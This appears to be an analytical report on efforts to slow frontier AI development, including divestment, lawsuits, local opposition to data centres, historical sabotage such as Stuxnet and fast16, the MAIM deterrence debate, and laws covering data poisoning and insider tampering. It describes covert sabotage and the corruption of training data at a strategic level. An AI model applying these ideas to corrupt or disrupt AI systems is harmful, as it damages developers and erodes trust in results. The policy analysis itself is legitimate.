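Divestment means selling an investment, or refusing to buy it, for ethical or political reasons. When an investor sells a share on a stock exchange, another investor buys it and the company's bank balance does not change. Divestment affects the company only if enough people sell to lower the share price, because the company would then raise less from each new share.

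Economists have found that divestment has a weak effect on a company's cost of capital. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that the increase depends on how much money the divesting investors control, how much of the market they avoid, and how closely the avoided shares move with the rest of the market. At the levels of ethical investing they observed, the effect was too small to change what companies build. Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that investors keep their shares and use their votes instead.

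AI is an unusual target for divestment because the companies involved make up a large part of the stock market. If many investors sold at once, others could not easily absorb the shares. But a fund that avoided all of these companies would also give up a large part of the market's returns, which makes mass divestment less likely. No one appears to have published a measurement of how divestment has affected a frontier developer's funding.

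Voting would not give campaigners much influence over Anthropic either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and is held through a company controlled by Anthropic's co-founders. A separate trust elects a majority of the board. Even if every other shareholder voted to slow the company's research, the founders could outvote them. Investors who dislike the company's plans can decline to buy its shares, but Anthropic has spent very little of the money it has already raised.

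### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, asking a court in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology might one day destroy humanity.

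The plaintiffs argue that no other industry is allowed to treat developing unsafe products as inevitable. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) emphasises the danger that advanced models could spread biological weapons and cyberattacks. The companies' own warnings are useful evidence for the plaintiffs, but a court could accept that a technology is dangerous without finding that its makers broke the law.

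The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs name five practices as unlawful. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and developing AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general.

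Congress has not banned either practice, so the plaintiffs need another legal basis for calling the work unlawful or unfair. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have also had to show that they lost money or property themselves. To stop the work before trial, they would have to persuade the judge that they were likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than a temporary ban.

By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, so the lawsuits had not yet had a measured effect on development. The companies will have to pay lawyers, but the expense is trivial for companies of their size.

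A successful suit would have a much larger effect than a boycott, because a court order could stop five of the leading developers at once. The order would not directly bind developers outside the court's reach, including those in China, and they might try to hire the people and rent the chips that the five companies no longer needed.

### Local opposition to data centres

Residents have affected AI companies' plans more clearly than boycotts or lawsuits have, because data centre developers need permission to build. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data centres. EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) places 21 of them in Ohio, using a count by Ballotpedia, an online guide to American elections. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 votes, according to Stanciuc's *Data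 centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026).

American opinion had turned quickly against local AI data centres, according to polls cited in IT之家's *曝Anthropic招股书把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. In May, Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, later found that 75% opposed one near their home, up from 42% a year earlier, when 43% were in favour.

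Most people who vote against data centres are not trying to slow AI research. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns. Someone who votes against a data centre because it might raise electricity prices may use ChatGPT every day and be happy for the company to build elsewhere. These voters also have no connection to the few people who have threatened or attacked officials.

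According to IT之家, investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's chief financial officer in August how slower construction of data centres might affect the company. *As Anthropic's IPO Looms, The Company Faces A Significant Risk* (Tiarsmith, 2026) cites an Oxford economist who thinks that local zoning boards and town halls are the biggest threat to the company's ambitions. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* names computing and energy as Anthropic's biggest hurdles, ahead of regulation.

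Votes and investors' worries do not show how much computing capacity developers have lost. A local decision can lead to several outcomes:

- A company may cancel the project. In September 2025, Google withdrew its plan for a large data centre in Indianapolis shortly before the city council was due to vote on it.
- It may redesign or move the project. In August 2025, the council in Tucson, Arizona, refused to bring a proposed data centre into the city, which would have supplied its water. The developer went ahead outside the city's boundaries with a design that needed less water.
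- It may wait for a permit, a court decision or a new council, then build much the same thing later.

Estimates of the money at stake often combine blocked and delayed projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American data center projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed up to March 2025. Of that, $18 billion (28%) was blocked and $46 billion was delayed. Even the $18 billion is an upper limit on the investment lost to the industry, because a company that gives up one site can spend the money at another. Announced values can also overstate what a company would have built.

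The same problem applies to November's votes. EconoTimes reports that a measure in Sunbury, Ohio, could put a planned $2 billion Amazon data centre at risk. AI developers would lose little or no capacity if Amazon built it in a neighbouring county instead. If every suitable county passed a similar measure, Amazon would have nowhere nearby to build.

Delay still costs something. As an invented example, suppose a developer expects ten gigawatts of new capacity at the start of a year, and local disputes hold up 5% of it for six months. Its average new capacity over the year would be

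5% × 6/12 = 2.5%

below plan. It could make up the difference by renting chips elsewhere at a higher price or by giving its customers less. It would train fewer or smaller models only if it could do neither. If disputes held up half of the new capacity for a year, the shortfall would be 50%, which would be much harder to hide from a research schedule.

Local opposition could therefore become the most effective lawful restraint on AI development, even though most of its supporters do not intend this. It would most affect companies that have not yet secured sites, since existing data centres would keep running. Companies could build more of their capacity in countries with less opposition, but they would then face export controls on chips and, in some places, a greater risk of war.

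### Suspected foreign accounts

In August 2026, the social media platform X said it had found a network of 200,000 fake accounts that it suspected were Chinese. It said 200 of them had posted about data centres in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy", according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). Those 200 accounts were 0.1% of the network, so data centres were at most a small part of its activity.

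The accusation is plausible because China competes with the United States in AI, and American data centres are central to that competition. There is also a precedent. In 2022, the security company Mandiant reported that a pro-Chinese network had used fake accounts, some posing as local residents, to oppose a rare-earth processing plant in Texas that would have competed with Chinese suppliers. Mandiant found that the campaign attracted little engagement from real people.

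However, the evidence for the newer claim comes from X alone. X belongs to SpaceX, which builds AI data centres and rents computing power to other developers, so it has a commercial interest in how people see opponents of data centres. The finding may be true, but it needs independent confirmation, and no outside researchers appear to have published a check of who ran the accounts. The headline of Nitzberg (2026), *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, presents the Chinese connection as established, although X itself called the accounts "suspected".

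It is even harder to show that the accounts changed anyone's mind. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that they had thousands of followers. In Heatmap's polls, opposition to nearby data centres rose by 33 percentage points in a year, equivalent to more than 80 million American adults. The accounts' followers, some of whom may also have been fake, could account for only a tiny part of that change.

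The accounts might have affected opinion in one small town more than the results of a national poll. To test this, researchers would need to know which places the posts mentioned, how many residents saw them, and whether opinion there changed more than in similar places. X's announcement doesn't include that comparison. The November votes also went the same way almost everywhere, which is more consistent with widespread local concern than with a few successful operations.

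Foreign propagandists often repeat opinions that citizens already hold, because those opinions are easier to spread. A fake account copying a resident's complaint about electricity bills does not make the resident a foreign agent. Companies and officials who suggest otherwise may strengthen the opposition by appearing to dismiss it. A better response is to remove accounts that misrepresent who runs them and answer the residents' objections on their merits.

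### Huntingdon Life Sciences

The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences is the best-known attempt to stop a company by pressuring the businesses that financed it. Huntingdon was a British laboratory that tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. In 1997, a television documentary showed its staff hitting dogs. Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) two years later to close the company down.

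Some supporters protested lawfully, while others committed crimes against Huntingdon's employees and the companies that did business with it. Campaigners believed that animals suffered greatly and unnecessarily at the laboratory. Its defenders replied that the law required animal tests before people could try new medicines, and that intimidating employees and their families was wrong whatever the cause.

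The effect on Huntingdon's finances was severe:

- **Banking.** The Royal Bank of Scotland stopped lending to the company in January 2001. Stephens, an American investment bank, took over the debt but withdrew the following year. When no commercial bank in Britain would provide an account, the government arranged one at the Bank of England.
- **Insurance.** The insurance broker Marsh ended its relationship with Huntingdon in 2002. The British government then provided the cover that the company needed in order to employ people.
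- **Stock listing.** Huntingdon lost its market makers in London, the firms that stood ready to trade its shares, and moved its parent company to the United States. In September 2005, the New York Stock Exchange postponed the new parent's listing on the day trading was due to begin. The shares finally started trading on one of the exchange's electronic markets in December 2006.

Courts in both countries sent leading campaigners to prison. In 2006, an American jury convicted six people and the campaign's American organisation, and the six received sentences of one to six years. In January 2009, a British court sentenced seven people to four to eleven years for conspiracy to blackmail. More convictions followed, and SHAC ended its campaign in 2014.

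Huntingdon survived. Its parent company's revenue reached about $240 million in 2008, well above its level at the start of the decade. In 2009, a company controlled by the parent's chairman bought out the other shareholders, which ended its dependence on the stock market. In 2015, Huntingdon merged with another supplier to animal researchers to form Envigo.

The campaign therefore made finance scarce and expensive but did not close the laboratory or end animal testing. It came closest to success in 2001, when Huntingdon had little cash and few possible lenders. Lawful and criminal pressure coincided, so we cannot tell from the record how much each contributed. A government may take the place of a company's private banks and insurers when it considers the company's work important, even if the company is small.

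Today's frontier developers are far larger than Huntingdon's parent company was. At its third-quarter rate, OpenAI earns as much in a little over two days as that company did in all of 2008. Anthropic's cash would cover many years of unprofitable research at its present pace. A bank that refused to serve either developer would leave profitable business to its competitors.

The developers' most important partners also have reasons to stay. Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceX's AI division and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of Anthropic's $475 billion in cloud commitments, or about 82%, so they would lose a major customer by leaving. Most of Huntingdon's bankers and brokers, by contrast, earned so little from the laboratory that they lost almost nothing by dropping it.

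AI developers are more exposed than Huntingdon in another respect. Once Huntingdon had a loan and a bank account, its customers' fees could cover its costs, whereas OpenAI spends about twice what it earns. OpenAI can easily replace one hostile investor, but it could not keep spending at its present rate if investors in general lost confidence.

Disappointing results seem more likely than campaigners to cause such a loss, but so far neither has. In October, OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Landymore says the discrepancy fuelled talk of an AI bubble. By November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

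## What past sabotage achieved, and proposals to deter AI projects by it

Governments have long sabotaged their rivals' technical programmes. The best-documented campaigns delayed their targets by a few months to perhaps two years, and the targets usually rebuilt. Even so, a 2025 proposal would have governments deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. Critics doubt that a government could detect such an attempt in time, stop it, or avoid starting a war by trying.

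### Four campaigns compared

Three of these campaigns were the work of states. CLODO was a small underground group in France.

| Campaign | Aim | Known damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy water, 1942–1944 | Keep a scarce material from German nuclear researchers | Production equipment, about 500 kg of heavy water and most of a later shipment | Months of lost production; effect on a German bomb disputed |
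| CLODO, 1980–1983 | Resist the use of computers for surveillance and control | Equipment and records at several offices | None known |
| fast16, from about 2005 | Mislead designers of nuclear weapons, probably in Iran | False results in computer simulations | Unknown |
| Stuxnet, about 2007–2010 | Slow Iran's enrichment of uranium | About 1,000 centrifuges | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years |

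During the Second World War, German researchers depended on a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway for heavy water, a form of water that helps some nuclear reactors sustain a chain reaction. Britain's first attempt to destroy the equipment, in November 1942, failed when both gliders carrying the troops crashed. Forty-one men died, including survivors whom the Germans executed. In February 1943, a small team of Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment and escaped without killing anyone.

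The Germans had the plant working again within a few months. American bombers attacked it in November 1943, killing about 20 civilians but doing little harm to the heavy-water equipment. Germany then decided to move the remaining stock, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian.

It is doubtful that this delayed a German bomb, because the German authorities had decided in 1942, before the first raid, against an all-out effort to build one. It is more likely to have hindered Germany's work on a reactor. Kurt Diebner, who led one of the German research groups, said after the war that losing the Norwegian supply was the main reason Germany never got a reactor to work. Historians also point to scientific mistakes, Allied bombing and rivalry between research groups. The Allies knew little of this at the time and acted on what they feared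 Germany might be doing.

### Stuxnet and fast16

The United States and Israel built Stuxnet to damage the centrifuges enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Kim Zetter reports that a Dutch agent installed the malware in the autumn of 2007 and it stayed hidden for three years. It damaged the centrifuges gradually and showed operators normal readings, so that engineers would look for ordinary faults. The attackers wanted to slow Iran down long enough to bring it back to negotiations.

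In December 2010, the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 Iranian centrifuges. The estimate relied on inspectors' counts of machines that Iran had replaced. Centrifuges of that type also often broke down without sabotage, so nobody can say exactly how many the attack destroyed.

Estimates of the time gained differ more widely. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that American officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka used inspectors' figures in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) to argue that Iran's enrichment capacity kept growing and that the attack may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it then fixed. Both accounts could be partly right, since output can rise and still be lower than it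 would have been without the attack.

By 2015, when Iran agreed to limit its programme, it had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges, about twice as many as before the Stuxnet attack. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and American and Israeli forces bombed Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. Iran also developed its own ability to attack computers. American officials blamed it for malware that wiped about 30,000 machines at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's programme by two years, but it did not settle the dispute, and it may have encouraged retaliation against companies that had nothing to do with the attack.

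In April 2026, the security company SentinelOne described a second piece of malware from the same period, called fast16, and suspected that it falsified engineering simulations. Symantec, which had earlier analysed Stuxnet, confirmed this the following month in *Fast16*. It found that the malware altered results only when its victims were simulating explosions of the kind that set off a nuclear weapon. The malware supported up to ten versions of the simulation software, which suggests that the attackers followed their victims' updates for years. They also added support for an old version after a newer one, and Symantec thinks puzzled engineers may have gone back to the older software in search of better results.

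David Albright, the physicist who founded the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zetter that Iran was the likely target, although he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. Albright thinks fast16 made sound designs look like failures, so engineers wasted time and lost confidence trying to fix a problem that did not exist. Symantec leaves open whether the false results made good designs look bad or bad ones look good, and says nobody knows how the engineers reacted.

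No one has published an estimate of the delay, and Iran may have had little weapons work to delay. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped this work in 2003, while Israeli and German agencies believed that it had resumed in 2005. Two objections to SentinelOne's account of fast16 don't affect what Symantec found in the code. The Chinese security company Antiy called the disclosure propaganda in *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*. Zero Day reports that attackers were preparing fast16 and Stuxnet at about the same time, although SentinelOne dated fast16 to five years before Stuxnet became public.

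Fast16 is the closest historical parallel to secretly corrupting an AI developer's work, because it left machines running but made their results wrong. It spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a simulation on a colleague's machine would have got the same false answer. An independent check would have to run on equipment and software that the attacker had not reached.

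### CLODO

The French group CLODO (roughly, the Committee for Liquidating or Subverting Computers) set fire to equipment and records at the Toulouse offices of two computer companies, Philips Data Systems and CII-Honeywell-Bull, in 1980. In 1983, it attacked a government computer centre and the offices of Sperry, an American manufacturer. In an interview that year, members described themselves as computer workers and objected that the powerful used computers to watch, classify and control people.

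Others in France shared that concern, and public alarm about government files had led the country to pass a data protection law in 1978. The law, which still restrains companies and officials, shows that people with similar worries had a lawful way to act on them. The police never identified CLODO's members, so they escaped punishment, but the group had no visible effect on the industry. Companies replaced what they had lost, and France went on to install millions of terminals for Minitel, an early home computer network.

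CLODO had motivated members who apparently knew the industry from the inside, but it could damage only one office at a time, and no office was essential. The heavy-water raiders had a single plant to attack, but even there Germany repaired the equipment and the Allies had to return twice.

### What the record leaves out

Four campaigns cannot establish a success rate for sabotage, partly because failures often stay secret when attackers have no reason to publicise them. One apparent failure became public only when Reuters reported in 2015 that the United States had tried a similar attack on North Korea's nuclear programme at about the time of Stuxnet, but had failed to reach the isolated computers.

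Successful sabotage can also stay hidden, especially if the victims blame ordinary faults. Fast16 first came to light through a reference in a stolen American intelligence tool that was leaked in 2017. A SentinelOne researcher found a sample in 2019 but could not work out its purpose, and he and a colleague eventually used AI to analyse it. The first public description came more than 20 years after the attack.

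These gaps bias the record in opposite directions, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Estimates of the damage from well-known attacks are also suspect, because attackers benefit from exaggerating it and victims from denying it.

### Export controls on chips

A state can openly slow a rival by refusing to sell it certain goods. In October 2022, the US government began requiring licences, which it rarely granted, to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It later tightened the rules, which also cover many foreign chips made with American technology. China calls the controls coercive and has complained to the World Trade Organization. But the United States publishes its rules, companies can challenge them in court, and the rules do not damage anything China already owns.

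Chinese companies adapted to the restrictions. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made weaker versions for China that met the first rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them, reorganising the training to work around their slower connections. Other companies rented computing power abroad, used Chinese chips or bought smuggled ones. In December 2025, American prosecutors described one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips.

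The controls have still had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a shortage of money. The resulting delay is harder to estimate. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025, and the gap was still measured in months in late 2026. Chinese developers were already behind when the controls began, so the controls may explain only part of the gap. They may also have prevented China from catching up or overtaking.

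Measuring the gap between the best models also misses some of the effect of sabotage. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country with too few chips might be unable to compete even if it had the same models. A country with half as many chips can run about half as many copies of a model, which matters if those copies do research or military work.

Governments can also reverse export controls more easily than they can undo sabotage. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Being easy to reverse makes controls useful in bargaining but unreliable for slowing AI development over the long term. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which would weaken later controls.

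### The argument for mutual sabotage

Limiting the spread of advanced chips is one part of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Its best-known idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all mental work, and it has four steps:

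1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelmed its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, every country would be in danger.
2. Rivals could not rely on a promise to use such power peacefully, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to disrupt it, because frontier development needs large, expensive facilities that are hard to hide or protect. They would begin with limited, covert interference and go further if that failed.
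4. Each government would know this and expect its own bid for dominance to fail. It would therefore hold back, and both sides would have a reason to agree on limits and inspections.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show why retaliation matters. Let *π* be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage to the attacker if it does not, and *I* the cost of attacking. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

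(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Victory has to be worth 102 if the strike has a 50% chance of success, and 10,000 if the chance is 1%. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success low, so waiting is the better choice. In a race to superintelligence, the loser might have no means of retaliating once the winner had built it, so waiting would no longer be safe.

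Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM relies on a rival disrupting the project before it is complete, not on retaliation. This answers the comparison with nuclear weapons, but it means that MAIM works only if the rival notices the project in time and the sabotage succeeds.

It is also unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney separates the two and estimates the prediction's chances, using China as the rival and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down:

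0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The 25% result is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39%, and lowering each by ten gives 15%. Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more, but on his definitions the first two steps are enough for that, and their combined probability is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. On these numbers, there is a 17% chance that attacks delay the work without producing restraint, so deterrence is not much less likely to fail in this damaging way than to succeed.

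### Seeing the danger in time

Deterrence works only if each government knows roughly how advanced the other's AI is. David Abecassis observes in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. A model's abilities can also improve after its main training, when engineers connect it to tools or train it further. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge all this from a distance. Jason Ross Arnold makes a similar case in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

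Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot see without those inspections. It could threaten other targets to gain access, but that would be blackmail, and a rival has good reasons to resist it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that states will not build inspection systems until something forces them to. This is a fair argument for the value of inspections, but it leaves open how deterrence would work before they exist.

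The next difficulty is deciding what should provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a threshold they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Abecassis thinks superintelligence could follow too quickly for a response, and that developers will approach the threshold so gradually that no single step justifies an attack.

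Events since then support Abecassis on the second point. AI agents now write much of the code at the leading developers, and no government is known to have attacked a frontier project in response. People still choose the research goals and approve important changes, so the threshold of no human involvement may lie ahead, but there is no agreement on how little involvement would meet it.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a vague threshold can still deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because both sides would recognise a national blackout, even if they disagreed about the response, but they might disagree about whether a fully automated research programme existed.

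MAIM also depends on how fast AI improves. A rival may not react in time if progress is very fast, and it has little reason to attack if progress is slow enough for it to keep up. Delaney thinks MAIM could work if progress happens over months to years. Experts disagree about how fast AI will improve, but a government would have to rely on a forecast of it.

### Stopping a project or only delaying it

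RAND researchers were among the first critics of MAIM. One of them, Mazarr, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could strike the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued earlier that frontier data centres are too big and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that protecting them would be slow and laborious. Frontier training also takes place at relatively few sites, so an attacker might not need to strike hundreds. But developers could respond by spreading training across more sites, even if that made it slower.

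Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project and not to prevent it. Developers can go back to a checkpoint, replace damaged hardware or move the work elsewhere. He cites the estimate that Stuxnet affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. Suppose an attack kept 11% of a developer's chips out of use throughout a project that should have taken 24 months. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would take

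24 / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 27 months

A three-month delay could matter if the rival was two months behind, but it would not prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Iran's strikes on Amazon in March 2026 did far more damage to one cloud region, yet most customers resumed work elsewhere. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects and both continued more slowly, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

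Delay may not be enough to deter. If superintelligence is worth *V* to a state, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage would stop it with probability *p*, then a state that weighs only the average result will go ahead whenever

(1 − *p*)*V* > *C*

If the prize is worth 100 times what the attempt costs, trying is a bad bet only if sabotage succeeds more than 99% of the time. Governments are usually more cautious than this calculation implies, and Abecassis accepts that fear of losing a huge investment could hold some of them back. But MAIM's premise is that the prize is close to world domination, and the more valuable the prize, the harder it is to deter anyone from pursuing it.

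The RAND critics argue that a state that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. It therefore has little to gain by giving way unless the attacker also threatens something else. Abecassis concludes that MAIM would have to rely on such wider threats, which are more likely to lead to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. The threat would push a determined rival towards less risky methods and make it divert money from research to protection. If the rival ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. This defence is reasonable, but more modest than the original claim that each side would hold back because it expected to fail.

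MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that someone who favoured MAIM might oppose level 5 security, the standard meant to withstand the most capable states. But weaker security would also make it easier for a foreign state to steal a model or corrupt it secretly, and a company cannot easily block those attacks while staying vulnerable to the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

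### Attribution and escalation

In nuclear deterrence, the victim can usually tell who launched the missiles. But Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods so well that investigators would blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM does not require identifying the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage discourages a project no matter who the saboteur is.

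The history of covert sabotage exposes a weakness in that reply. Stuxnet and fast16 were useful because the victims did not know they were under attack. An engineer who blames a software fault for a failed test learns nothing about what a foreign government will tolerate. For sabotage to work as a warning, the target has to recognise it as sabotage and understand what prompted it, and the attacker then loses much of the protection that secrecy offers. The first limited attacks in a MAIM campaign are therefore unlikely to be both deniable and clear as warnings.

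An attack that the victim recognises could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might think it safer to let the United States win the AI race than to risk that response. If China did attack, American leaders might find it politically impossible to back down.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues predicted a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both sides would watch for signs of a breakthrough and easily misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that misjudgement is a serious danger, but they blame the race itself. They think a known sequence of increasingly severe responses would give both sides time to stop. They describe the threat of sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total power, while the RAND critics call it "unilateral and coercive". Both descriptions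 could be accurate, since a government might sincerely believe it was defending itself when it bombed a project that would have failed anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with American efforts to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Those efforts lasted more than 20 years, included sabotage, sanctions and negotiation, and led to open war. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them, so either would take a much greater risk by attacking the other. The Iranian case is good evidence that a state may attack a technology it fears, but it does little to show that the threat of attack keeps the peace.

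### Alternatives to threatening sabotage

Abecassis would move the threshold much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors could see a chip factory more easily than a change in how researchers use AI, and Gwern also considered chip-making the point at which states had most control. However, the earlier threshold would prevent or delay many useful products. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed a more drastic measure, an international ban on frontier development that member countries would enforce by airstrike if necessary. This differs from MAIM because the limits would come from an agreement, though that would probably matter little to a country that had refused to join.

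Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, rather than threaten to. Both would also gather better intelligence, keep pace in research and protect their infrastructure so well that a surprise attack would achieve little. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat, and he reports that Chinese officials do not currently seem to expect such a moment either. If he is wrong about the pace and one side suddenly takes the lead, the two governments might not trust each other enough to keep their promises.

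*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against whatever AI-based weapons a rival develops, instead of trying to win the race or restrict it. This avoids having to find a threshold, but it does nothing to slow a project that might escape human control, which is one of the dangers that led Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to propose MAIM.

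Game theorists have asked whether states might hold back without being threatened. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) sets out a model of when a pause would serve a state's own interests, and describes earlier work that treats the race as a trust dilemma. In such a situation, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will do the same. As an invented example, suppose a state values mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 8, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. If *q* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is the better choice when

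10*q* > 8*q* + 2(1 − *q*)

which means when *q* is above 50%. If the state valued racing alone at 12 instead, it would race whatever it expected the other side to do, and trust alone would not be enough.

In the first case, inspections help by raising each state's confidence in the other. Sabotage could lower that confidence, because a state that has just lost a data centre is unlikely to believe that its rival wants mutual restraint. In the second case, a state would need some penalty or reward to change its choice, and the threat of sabotage might serve as the penalty. No government appears to have adopted MAIM as official policy, so nobody has yet seen how a nuclear-armed rival would respond to it.

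## Law, security standards and public policy

Governments mostly deal with attacks on AI developers through ordinary criminal law and voluntary security advice, rather than by threatening counter-sabotage. The law is fairly clear about arson, hacking and tampering by employees, but much less clear about people who put false text on their own websites for crawlers to collect. No court appears to have decided such a case.

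### Break-ins, damage and insider tampering

Setting fire to a data centre is the same crime as setting fire to a warehouse, but the penalty can be much heavier if the arsonist is working for a foreign state. Under the UK's National Security Act 2023, sabotage on behalf of a foreign power carries a maximum sentence of life in prison, and the offence covers electronic systems and information as well as buildings.

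The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on computer crime, forbids entering a computer without authorisation. A separate provision forbids knowingly sending information, code or commands in order to cause unauthorised damage. The Act defines damage to include harm to the integrity of data, so it should cover secretly altered training data as well as deleted files. If the victim loses at least $5,000 in a year, a first offender can get up to ten years in prison. The cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts towards that sum, so 25 hours of an engineer's time at $200 an hour would be enough.

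Employees are harder to prosecute for unauthorised access because they often have permission to use the systems they misuse. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people do not break the access rule just by misusing information they are allowed to see. But the rule on damage still applies to them. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who deleted hundreds of backup files before leaving a company. He argued that deleting files was part of his job, but the court held that his job did not permit him to harm the system. The same reasoning should apply to an engineer who corrupts training data, although no American court appears to have tried such a case.

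The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair a program or the reliability of data or being reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Data poisoning closely fits the wording about the reliability of data, but prosecutors must also prove that the act was unauthorised and that the defendant knew it.

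### False text on one's own site

A website owner who feeds false text to an AI developer's crawler does not break into anything, because the crawler requests the page. According to Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (2026), the legal position of individuals is unclear, and American or British computer crime laws may apply.

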